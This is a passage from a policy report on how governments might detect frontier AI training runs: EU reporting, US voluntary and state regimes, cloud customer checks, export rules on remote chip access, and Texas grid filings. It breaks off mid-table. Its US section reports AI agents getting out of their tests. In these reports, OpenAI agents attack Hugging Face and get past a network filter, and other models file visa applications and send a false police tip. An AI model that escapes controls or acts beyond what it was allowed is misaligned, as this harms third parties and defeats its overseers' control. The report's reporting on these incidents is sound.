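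Operators must report the site's name, owner, operator, municipality and opening date, along with its floor area, installed power, data traffic, and energy and water use. They do not have to list AI chips, tenants or computing jobs. After a first round in September 2024, reports are due every May 15 and cover the previous calendar year. If a training run began in a new building in January 2026, the building might not appear in the database until May 2027, about 16 months later. The database was also incomplete from the start, because many operators who were required to report in the first round did not.

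The Commission thus has separate records for models and data centres. The only entries they might share are a company's name and a quantity of energy.

Matching by name would have the same limits as under the American proposal, and would fail for any developer that rents, because the energy report leaves out the tenant.

Energy use is a less reliable way to link a model to a site. A 29-day run on 100,000 H100s, at about 130 megawatts, would use some 90 gigawatt-hours, or 8% of the roughly 1,140 gigawatt-hours the same site would use running all year. The annual total would not distinguish the run from eleven months of answering customers' questions. An official could rule out every site that used less than 90 gigawatt-hours in the year, but could not tell which of the remaining sites hosted the run. The official would also need the model's energy figure, which is in the documentation that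 providers hand over only on request.

The energy database also covers only sites in the EU, while the largest sites known to Epoch AI, such as Colossus 2 and New Carlisle, are in the United States. Even a perfect match between the two databases would therefore not identify the buildings where most of the models reported to the Commission are trained. Outsiders could not attempt the match, because the EU publishes the energy data only as totals and keeps the notifications confidential. Asking developers on the notification form where they will train the model would achieve more than trying to combine the records.

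### Criticism of the 10^25 threshold

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pressed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about advanced AI, also supported a revision. The threshold dates from 2023, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed it within months.

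The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act. It planned to brief member states in September 2025, but by April 2026 it had not committed to an update. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and postponed work on energy reporting under the act.

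In its guidelines, the European Commission defends training computation as a relevant measure of a model's capabilities and points to ways of correcting the result when the threshold misclassifies a model. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model is not among the most advanced, though its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact justify it.

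As with the American thresholds, a low threshold does not make frontier runs hard to find. Each notice includes the amount of computation, so an official could sort a hundred notices by that amount and read the top ten. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would spare many smaller developers from assessing risks that their models may not pose, and would still cover a run the size of Grok 4's. But a developer whose early estimate fell just short of 10^26 could then start training without telling the Commission.

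## Voluntary access in the United States and OpenAI's paused runs of 2026

The EU expects developers to announce a large model while it is still in training. Since January 2025, American authorities have relied mostly on what developers choose to tell them, usually shortly before a release or after something has gone wrong. The federal government set up several such voluntary arrangements in 2026. OpenAI paused some of its largest training work in the same months, which provides a real case for testing them.

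### Access before a release

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones are covered.

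A planned release therefore triggers officials' access. Suppose a company trains a model from September 1 to September 30 and plans to give it to trusted partners on December 1. If officials got the full 30 days, their access would begin on November 1, 61 days after the run started and a month after it ended. The company could tell officials about the model earlier, but it would choose when. Officials might never hear about a model that the company kept for its own use.

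The order does not mention training sites, chips or amounts of computation. The framework could include broader requests, but the White House has not published it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on August 4 to end confusion about the rules. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) complained that outsiders could not tell when the 30 days began, what justified an extension or what happened when the time ran out. OpenAI had just completed a two-week restricted rollout of its GPT-5.6 model on those terms.

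Under an older, similar arrangement, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that give its Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not include every frontier company or provide for public reporting of the tests. The access helps specialists judge what a model can do, but the main training run is normally over by the time they receive it.

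### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to monitor their models during training and after release. An internal team checks that monitoring, an external auditor assesses it, and a board committee oversees the result.

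This covers training runs directly, but the information stays with the company and the auditor it hires. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not create a government-appointed auditor. At a meeting on December 3, the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and to aim for a first board review of compliance by January 31, 2027, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor with good access might soon know a great deal about a company's runs, but officials would still have to ask for that information. Amazon, whose campus in New Carlisle leads one ranking of the largest sites, was not among the six signatories.

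Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due in February 2027.

The Force's first test came within a week, when Anthropic told the State Department on October 8 that a model in testing had filed 20 visa applications on a live government website. The Force responded that disclosing such incidents was a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its statement gave no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration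 mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

The written guidance that followed on October 16 was voluntary. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, covers training and testing. It introduces the term "control incident" for significant actions that an AI agent takes without instruction and that compromise its operator's controls. The agencies ask companies to share such incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. These reports would reveal the existence of a training run only if something went wrong during it.

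At the start of December, it was still unsettled whether reporting was mandatory. MeriTalk (2026) reported on October 17 that the Force was considering mandatory requirements, a week after it had declared that they already applied. In November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of designing the process, was still working on protocols with the companies. A developer that did not report would be defying the White House, which had not said what the consequences would be.

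### State laws

California already has a binding law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The act also protects employees who report certain dangers.

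Its third trigger is internal use. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. Officials could learn from these summaries about a capable model that the company has not released, but the act does not require the summaries to list training jobs or name a data center. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold, but it does not have to notify the state when it starts.

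In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes SB 53 as an attempt to combine company disclosure with government verification, and reports that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also requires them to register with the state, a duty described in WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). A register helps identify who might be training a frontier model, but it would not show when they were doing so.

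### Senator Warner's bill

In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia proposed the Secure AI Act, S.5061, which would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that developers would have to hand over the model's weights and the software needed to run it, and enter the model in a public registry kept by NIST. A developer that failed to provide access could face penalties of at least $100,000 a day, but the government could not block the release.

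The bill would improve coverage, because a developer could no longer decline to take part, but it would do little to reduce lag. In the example of the September run, with a commercial release on December 1, the deadline for access would be November 10, 70 days after the run started. That is nine days later than the government would get access from a company using the whole voluntary window. The bill also defines a frontier model by its performance on dangerous tasks, which a developer can estimate in advance but can only measure once there is a model to test.

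A companion bill, S.5054, would require data centers with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts, enough for about 19,000 H100s, to report their expected electricity use and backup power at least 180 days before opening. The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency would publish the annual reports that followed. Officials could learn of a site long before its first training run, but not who would use its chips or for what. King & Spalding thought neither bill was likely to pass in its current form before the end of the session.

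The published terms of the main arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | What triggers disclosure | Who receives the information | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | A planned release to trusted partners | NSA and other federal agencies | No |
| NIST testing agreements | Release of a major new model | NIST's testing center | No |
| White House Accord | Continuous checks, including during training | The company's board and auditor | No |
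| Super Intelligence Force | An incident | Federal officials | Declared mandatory, no stated penalty |
| October guidance | An incident or near-miss | NIST and NSA | No |
| California's SB 53 | A release, an incident or a period of internal use | The public or the Office of Emergency Services | Yes |
| S.5061 (proposed) | A commercial release | NSA and a public registry | It would be |

The start of a training run triggers none of them.

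### OpenAI's pauses, July to September 2026

Between July and September, OpenAI stopped or delayed training several times after its AI agents broke out of their tests. Its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the first of these incidents, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the summer pauses. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports the August 18 announcement, and the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) covers September. The Australian case comes from *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026), an opinion article by the co-founder of a security company.

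In the table, a dash means that the date is unconfirmed. It does not mean that nobody was told.

| Event | When OpenAI knew | Notice to a government | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 18: an OpenAI system gains access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | By September 10 | September 10, to Australia | – |
| July 11–13: OpenAI agents in a security test attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | July 20 | – | The attack on July 16, OpenAI's part in it by August 6 |
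| August 7: OpenAI pauses internal work on its model Astra that falls short of stricter controls | Its own decision | – | August 7 |
| After July 20: OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning meant for products for two weeks | Its own decision | – | August 18 |
| Until August 28: OpenAI keeps its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold | Its own decision | – | The hold on August 18, the restart in September |
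| September 20: an agent in a training run gets past a network filter, and OpenAI stops that run | By September 25 | – | By September 27 |
| By September 25: OpenAI pauses other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Its own decision | – | By September 27 |

Australia waited 84 days for its notice. If a 29-day training run had begun on the day of the incident, it would have ended nearly eight weeks before the notice arrived. In the Hugging Face case, the victim disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source. A government that relied only on the developer would have learned of the attack after the public did.

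The August announcement was more useful, though OpenAI may not have intended it to be. Ten days before the hold ended, OpenAI said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold, which revealed that such a run was coming. The EU's two-week deadline does not guarantee that much warning. But the warning resulted from an accident, and OpenAI chose what to include in it.

The public descriptions were a poor guide to which runs had stopped. "Reinforcement learning meant for products" might cover one job or fifty, and in September OpenAI decided which of its models counted as the most capable. Only the run held until August 28 was identifiable as a single job. Officials may well have known more than the public. OpenAI already had a testing agreement with NIST and attended the White House meeting on August 4, so people on both sides could contact each other directly.

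Officials would have had a harder time finding the buildings used for training. With access to a model under the June order, they can test what it can do, but they cannot tell from its parameters where the developer trained it. Because OpenAI rents its chips, officials would have had to ask the company or its cloud providers where each job was running.

Confirming that a run had stopped would have been harder still. The August pause applied to one kind of training, and OpenAI could have switched the chips to experiments or to answering customers' questions. Even the broader pause in September left it free to run its less capable models. The data centers could therefore have stayed hot and busy throughout. OpenAI could also have resumed a run from a checkpoint at another site. A convincing check would need records of which jobs ran on which chips, and the June order gives officials no right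 to see them. Officials could have tried to compel answers under the Defense Production Act, but that would have taken a high-level decision.

All of the autumn's arrangements came too late for the September pause. The companies signed the Accord several days after it, and the incident guidance followed in October. A repeat of the September 20 episode would fit the guidance's definition of a control incident, and OpenAI would have a clear place to report it. But a purely precautionary pause might not fit any category. The guidance also leaves the decision to start or resume a run to the company's leadership, as the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) notes.

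### The case for voluntary exchange

Supporters argue that companies speak more freely to a listener who is not about to punish them. A frank incident report lists what failed, when the company noticed and what its engineers knew. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that these details would be just as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Near-misses are especially easy to keep quiet about because outsiders may never notice them. Clayton wants a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue that does not hold companies back.

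The Force seems to have taken this argument seriously in November, although accounts of its meeting differ. Shorouk News, an Egyptian newspaper relaying Bloomberg, reported that officials urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report them. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defenses AI has overwhelmed. The second version would help a victim such as Hugging Face, but it would give a developer much less reason to report an incident it had caused.

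Voluntary arrangements are also quick to set up. The June order allowed 60 days for a framework, while Warner's bill had little chance of passing that year. They can also protect secrets, because the order provides for confidentiality and safeguards against leaks by insiders. Developers get something in return. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no private company can match.

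These are good reasons for a company to talk about a model's dangers, but weaker reasons to reveal its training schedule, because the schedule would interest competitors and the government has little to offer in exchange for it.

### The case against it

The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. Even if they all join, officials cannot tell whether a company that says nothing for three months has started no large runs or has just not mentioned them. Requiring companies to file a report even when they have no runs to declare would at least make a false report an offence.

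De Mooy doubts that the present system is voluntary in practice. She says it relies on official pressure and on developers' judgment that resisting would be worse for them than complying, and she cites a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export control order. If she is right, the arrangement is less likely to produce candor, because companies that fear arbitrary treatment have a reason to be careful about what they reveal. It also lacks published rules that would let Congress or anyone else check how well it works. The government can more easily justify keeping the tests secret than withholding who has to submit a model and when.

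The record on how quickly companies disclose incidents is mixed. In July, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed, so a legal deadline that runs from discovery, like those in California and New York, would have shortened only the wait after that. The Australian case may be different, but the 84-day figure does not separate the time before OpenAI knew from the time after.

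Congress may revisit the question in 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting her FRONTIER Act to widen incident reporting and add disclosures about AI systems that help build their successors. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce and submit to regular reviews by registered outside evaluators (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Those evaluators could probably find out which runs were under way, but they would have to alert the department within 72 hours only if they saw an imminent danger.

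## Cloud customer records and the remote access rule of November 2026

The arrangements above depend mostly on developers to report their own training runs. But when a developer rents its chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, another company has records of the rental. Banks have long had to establish who their customers are and who owns those customers, a duty called know-your-customer, or KYC. American officials have tried since 2021 to impose a similar duty on cloud providers. In November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced a version of it for data centers abroad.

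### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider needs a customer's name, address and means of payment to bill them. Customers that want thousands of chips usually sign a contract well in advance, so the provider also knows how many chips they want, of what type and for how long. The provider's systems record which building the chips are in, how the network connects them, how many hours the customer has had them and how much power they draw.

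Chip-hours set a ceiling on the size of a training run. At 40% utilization, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours. A customer that used one million in a month cannot have completed more than a few percent of such a run, so the provider can rule out a full run that month without looking at the customer's jobs. Using 69 million does not prove that a customer did such a run, because it may have used them for other work.

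The provider normally cannot see the model, the training data or the purpose of the work. Large customers install their own software on the servers and encrypt their data, and their contracts limit what the provider may inspect. A provider that also manages the training software sees more, such as when each job starts. The customer's name can also be misleading if a reseller or a subsidiary signs the contract.

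Researchers have looked for ways to fill this gap without reading customers' data. Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that information most providers already have can reveal whether a large job is training or inference and how much computation it has used. In pre-training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so their power draw and network traffic rise and fall regularly. Inference usually consists of many smaller, independent jobs, and its load follows users' waking hours.

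*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, treats the same rhythm as a problem because swings on that scale can disturb the electricity grid. Its remedies include giving idle chips extra work and storing energy on site. Both would also make training harder to recognize from outside, even if the operator wasn't trying to hide it.

*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) released recordings of chip activity from labelled jobs, and fairly simple statistical methods could often identify the type of neural network running. Those jobs were tiny by frontier standards, and nobody had disguised them. A provider could probably recognize an ordinary customer's large pre-training run, but reinforcement learning looks more like inference. There is also much less reason to trust these signals when a customer wants to mislead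 the provider.

### The 2024 proposal on foreign customers

The day before he left office in January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. Its main target was hackers who rented American servers under false names. Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a duty to report foreign customers' large training runs, and the department combined both requirements in a proposed rule in January 2024.

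Under the proposal, providers would have had to record each foreign customer's name, address, contact details, source of payment, IP addresses and real owners. They would have kept these records themselves and sent the department a yearly certification that their checks met the standard, but not a list of customers.

A provider would have had 15 days to report to the department after a transaction that could result in a foreign customer training a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks, or after learning of such a transaction. A run provisionally had to exceed the thresholds for both computation and cluster speed to qualify under Biden's order. The report would have included the customer's name, the estimated computation, and the run's expected start and end dates.

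The provider could also have told officials which building the customer was using, a link missing from the other American reporting scheme. If a foreign developer had signed a contract on August 1 for a run starting on September 1, the department would have heard by August 16. If the provider had not realized what the chips were for until September 1, the report would have been due on September 16, halfway through a 29-day run.

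The duty was weak because a provider cannot normally see what a customer is using its computing power for. The provider would have had to infer a training run from the size of the order or ask the customer. The duty also covered only foreign customers, so it would have missed OpenAI and Anthropic.

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. This removed the instruction to collect reports on training, but Trump's own 2021 order on identity checks remained in force.

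### The rule on remote access

Export controls had already stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American chips. An October 2023 rule also barred exports to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not expressly address renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips (National Law Review, 2026), and Chinese companies could still rent time on the restricted chips.

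The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, days after a spying scandal linked to Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a foreign data center if the supplier knows that the center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies from certain countries. These are Macau and more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them.

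Total processing performance, or TPP, combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. For an H100, the calculation is

1,979 trillion operations per second × 8 bits = 15,832 TPP.

In the 16-bit format, the chip runs at half the speed on numbers twice as long, so the result is the same. The measure therefore avoids the ambiguity about number formats in Biden's order. Twelve million divided by 15,832 is just under 758, so a customer with 758 H100s is over the limit. The National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would also exceed it.

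At 40% utilization, 758 H100s deliver about 3×10^17 FLOP per second. They would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, and about a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. They draw about one megawatt, whereas BIS guidance from May 2025 had directed exporters' attention to data centers above ten megawatts. Any customer from a listed country that rents enough chips for a frontier training run will be far over the limit, but so will many customers that are not doing frontier training.

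Splitting the chips between sites does not necessarily avoid the limit, because it applies to "linked data centers" as well as single ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centers as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The links can be digital or physical, so this definition covers training across regions better than the single-site definition in Biden's order.

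A Chinese developer could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. A nine-month training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 11,000 of them, spread across 16 sites. Because all the sites would be working on one model, BIS would have a good argument that they were linked, though each operator might not know about the others. Summaries of the rule differ on whether the limit applies to each company or to all of a data center's customers from listed countries combined.

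According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the license requirement also covers a customer from outside the listed countries that trains models for a company from a listed country, takes part in that training or supplies the company with models. This closes an obvious way around the rule through an intermediary, but it requires the supplier to know the purpose of the customer's work, which even the data center operator normally cannot see.

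### What reaches the government, and when

The rule produces a lot of paperwork, but much of it stays with the companies.

| Record | Main contents | When BIS receives it |
|---|---|---|
| License application | The chips, the recipient and the intended use | Before the supply or change of use; within 90 days for existing services |
| Monthly report on chips for American companies in five countries | The parties, destination, end users, product, TPP, quantity and date | By the first business day of the following month |
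| Filing for a recommendation system | The customer, the TPP provided and the checks carried out | When a supplier claims the exemption |
| A data center's customer checks | Who the customers are and who owns or controls them | On request |

The monthly reports come from a separate part of the rule, which requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities, and the Commerce Secretary can designate more countries. In the five countries, a recipient with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States does not need a license as long as BIS receives the reports. The supplier files the reports, not the data center that receives the chips, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced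 AI Chips* (2026).

According to another National Law Review (2026) article, each report must identify the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents, the ultimate destination and any additional end users. It must also give the chips' export classification, product name, stock number, TPP and quantity, and the transaction date. Officials could add up the reports to estimate how much computing power each American company has in Malaysia. The reports need not describe the work or give a start date for any training or the chip-hours used, and the "ultimate destination" might not identify the building.

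Chips transferred on December 1, 2026, would appear in a report due by January 4, 2027. Installing and testing a large cluster takes time, so BIS would usually know about the chips before any big training run began on them. BIS would not learn from these reports when the run started, because they cover chip sales.

The customer checks contain the most useful information about users. BIS expects suppliers to "obtain and be able to provide" information about a foreign data center's checks, including whether companies or people from listed countries own or control any of its customers. Suppliers do not have to send this information to BIS routinely. If a data center refuses or cannot answer, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. A separate 2026 Federal Register rule on licenses to sell chips to China also requires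 buyers to screen their remote users.

Suppliers have the most influence over a data center operator while it is still buying chips, because an operator that has all the chips it wants has less reason to answer their questions. To compensate, the rule treats a change to a restricted use as a new transfer, so whoever holds the chips needs a license for it. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that suppliers must warn recipients of this. But BIS would learn of the change only if the operator applied for a license or someone else reported it.

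Data centers that already provided restricted access when the rule appeared have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Their applications could give BIS its first systematic list of foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies on a large scale, though it would include only operators that chose to apply. Those that do not apply "face future export restrictions", but WilmerHale points out that BIS did not say which existing prohibition the licenses would lift.

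BIS may also learn about older arrangements. It now says that the 2023 wording "for an entity" always covered data centers where a company from a listed country used more than half of the computing power, and it asks violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past deployments contestable. A company that accepted BIS's reading might disclose a training run two or three years after it ended.

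One exemption covers systems that only rank or suggest products and content, such as those of online shops. The supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much TPP it receives and what checks were made, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The same chips could just as easily train a language model, so a false claim to the exemption would be hard to detect from the filing alone.

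Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If this requirement applies to every large operator, the Malaysian government will have a fuller inventory than the monthly American reports can provide, since those reports leave out recipients without an American parent. It could also compare each site's declared chips with its power use. A site that declared 10,000 H100s but drew 40 megawatts, about three times what those chips need, would warrant an inspection. Neither figure would show who was using the chips or for what, and American officials would have to ask Malaysia for the data.

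### Three developers under the rule

Suppose three developers each train a model with 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s in September 2027. One rents its chips from an American cloud company, one owns its cluster, and one is the only tenant of a site that an American partner built for it. The table shows what information BIS would routinely receive under the November rule.

| Developer | Site in the United States | Site in Malaysia, Chinese parent company | Site in Malaysia, American parent company |
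|---|---|---|---|
| Rents from a cloud | Nothing | License application | Monthly chip reports naming the cloud company, and perhaps the developer as an end user |
| Owns its cluster | Nothing | License application for the chips | Monthly chip reports naming the developer |
| Uses a partner's dedicated site | Nothing | License application | Monthly chip reports naming the partner, and perhaps the developer as an end user |

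The column for the United States is empty because chips installed there have not left the country, and export rules govern only items that leave it or move around abroad. The National Law Review points out that the rule therefore doesn't even cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. The 2024 proposal would have covered that customer. The largest known sites are in the United States, so the rule covers almost none of the training runs at those sites.

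Coverage is much better for Chinese developers that rent chips abroad. A developer renting 100,000 H100s would have about 130 times the limit, so the supplier or operator would have to apply for a license before providing access. If it did, BIS would know the site, the chips and the user in advance, though not necessarily when training began. A Chinese developer that trained at home, on Chinese-made chips or on foreign ones already in the country, would leave no record with a foreign cloud provider.

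Customer records are easiest to interpret when a site is dedicated to one customer. When Amazon builds a campus for Anthropic, it knows who will use the chips, and no other tenant's power use or network traffic is mixed in with Anthropic's. But some developers buy their own chips and rent only the building and its electricity. Their landlords can report the power use but may not know which chips are inside. A company that owns both the building and the chips has no provider to keep customer records on it.

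### Egan and Heim's general scheme

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require know-your-customer checks for frontier AI development generally. The government would set a threshold of computing power high enough to exclude most customers and adjust it as the technology changed. Providers would verify the identity of customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would need staff able to design the scheme with industry and enforce it. It would also have to persuade other countries to adopt similar rules so that customers could not avoid the checks by moving to providers abroad.

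They argue that controls on rented computing power can be more precise than controls on chip sales. A seller has little control over how a chip is used after the sale, whereas a provider can limit how much computing power a customer gets and suspend access at any time. For a government that only wants information, the advantage is that the provider's records stay current, because the provider measures a customer's use continuously, while a chip sale happens only once.

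The scheme would cover far more of the leading developers than the November rule if the government applied it to domestic customers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Its coverage would also depend heavily on the threshold. If a developer rented 20,000 H100s from each of five providers, a duty that began at 50,000 would miss all five contracts, even though they total 100,000 chips. The government would have to set a lower threshold and add up each customer's use across providers, which no single provider could do.

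Routine reporting would matter just as much, because if providers only kept records until an official asked for them, a month-long run could end before anyone asked. A weekly list of customers with more than 10,000 H100s or the equivalent would reduce that delay to days. The list would identify only large users, so officials would still have to ask the developers which of them were training.

### Privacy, cost and legal authority

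A central list of who rents how many chips, and where, would need the same protection from theft as BIS's files on training runs. A high threshold would keep students, hospitals and small firms off the list, but the November rule's limit protects them less than it appears to. The limit determines who needs a license, while the rule's due-diligence note covers whether companies or people from listed countries own or control *any* of a data center's customers. A supplier may therefore want ownership details even about customers with only a few chips. Monitoring power and network traffic to classify jobs would be even more intrusive, and a government could reasonably reserve it for the few customers large enough to train a frontier model.

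Katten recommends that data centers screen customers and their owners, track each customer group's computing power across linked sites, and write audit rights into contracts. It also advises lenders to examine a borrower's customer list. These checks burden small operators more than large cloud companies, which already have staff to do them. A small operator in Thailand may not, and its suppliers could refuse to sell to it if its answers are incomplete.

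The most serious doubt about the November rule is whether BIS has the legal authority for it. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity over the cloud was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that BIS may lack the authority for parts of the rule. BIS can respond that it is regulating where chips go and how their holders use them, which export law has long allowed. That argument is stronger for new shipments than for services running on chips that an operator bought years ago.

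A general scheme for American customers would need a different legal basis, because export law does not cover chips that stay in the country. The Stored Communications Act also restricts what companies offering computing services to the public may tell the government about their customers without legal process. The Defense Production Act might support a survey of cloud companies, as it did for AI developers in January 2024, but a permanent duty to hand over customer records would be more legally secure if Congress enacted it.

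## Grid connection filings and power data in Texas

A company that owns both its building and its chips has no cloud provider to keep records on it, but it still needs electricity. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts and may need new power lines and substations, so its owner usually has to approach the local utility long before the chips arrive. In Texas, the Public Utility Commission supervises the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages the main grid. In August 2026, the governor ordered both bodies to audit the data centers waiting to connect.

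Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025 to regulate these requests. It requires the commission to set standards for any new or expanded connection where total demand at a single site exceeds 75 megawatts, according to Foley & Lardner's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. That is enough power for about 58,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 50 days. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at Meta, reports that Nvidia's GB200 delivers twice the H100's performance per watt, so a site full of GB200s could stay below the threshold and finish the same run in under a month.

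### From the request to the electricity bill

The developer first asks the transmission utility, which owns the high-voltage lines, for a connection of a certain size at a certain place. Under Senate Bill 6, the developer must show that it controls the site, describe its backup generators and put up financial security. It must also tell the utility whether it has a similar request pending elsewhere in Texas. The applicant is often a property company or a subsidiary created for one project, so an official looking for an AI developer may not recognize its name.

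ERCOT and the utility then study whether the grid can carry the load. They used to study each project separately, in a system built for 40 to 50 projects, but ERCOT received 225 new requests in 2025. New arrivals made each study out of date almost as soon as it was finished, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. ERCOT now plans to study projects together, starting with a group called Batch Zero. To join it, most applicants had to put up $50,000 per megawatt by July 24, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The results are due by April 9, 2027, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT*.

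If the grid can take the load, the developer and the utility sign an agreement that sets the site's peak demand. According to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*, a draft rule of March 2026 would let a customer get all its remaining security back only after running at the contracted peak for five years. A developer that contracted for far more power than it needed would then lose money, so the agreement would be a better guide to the site's size than the original request.

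In most of the state, once the site is connected, a retail company sells it electricity, and the local utility delivers the power and reads the meter. The meter normally records consumption in 15-minute blocks.

| Step | Who holds the record | What it contains | Whose name is on it | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
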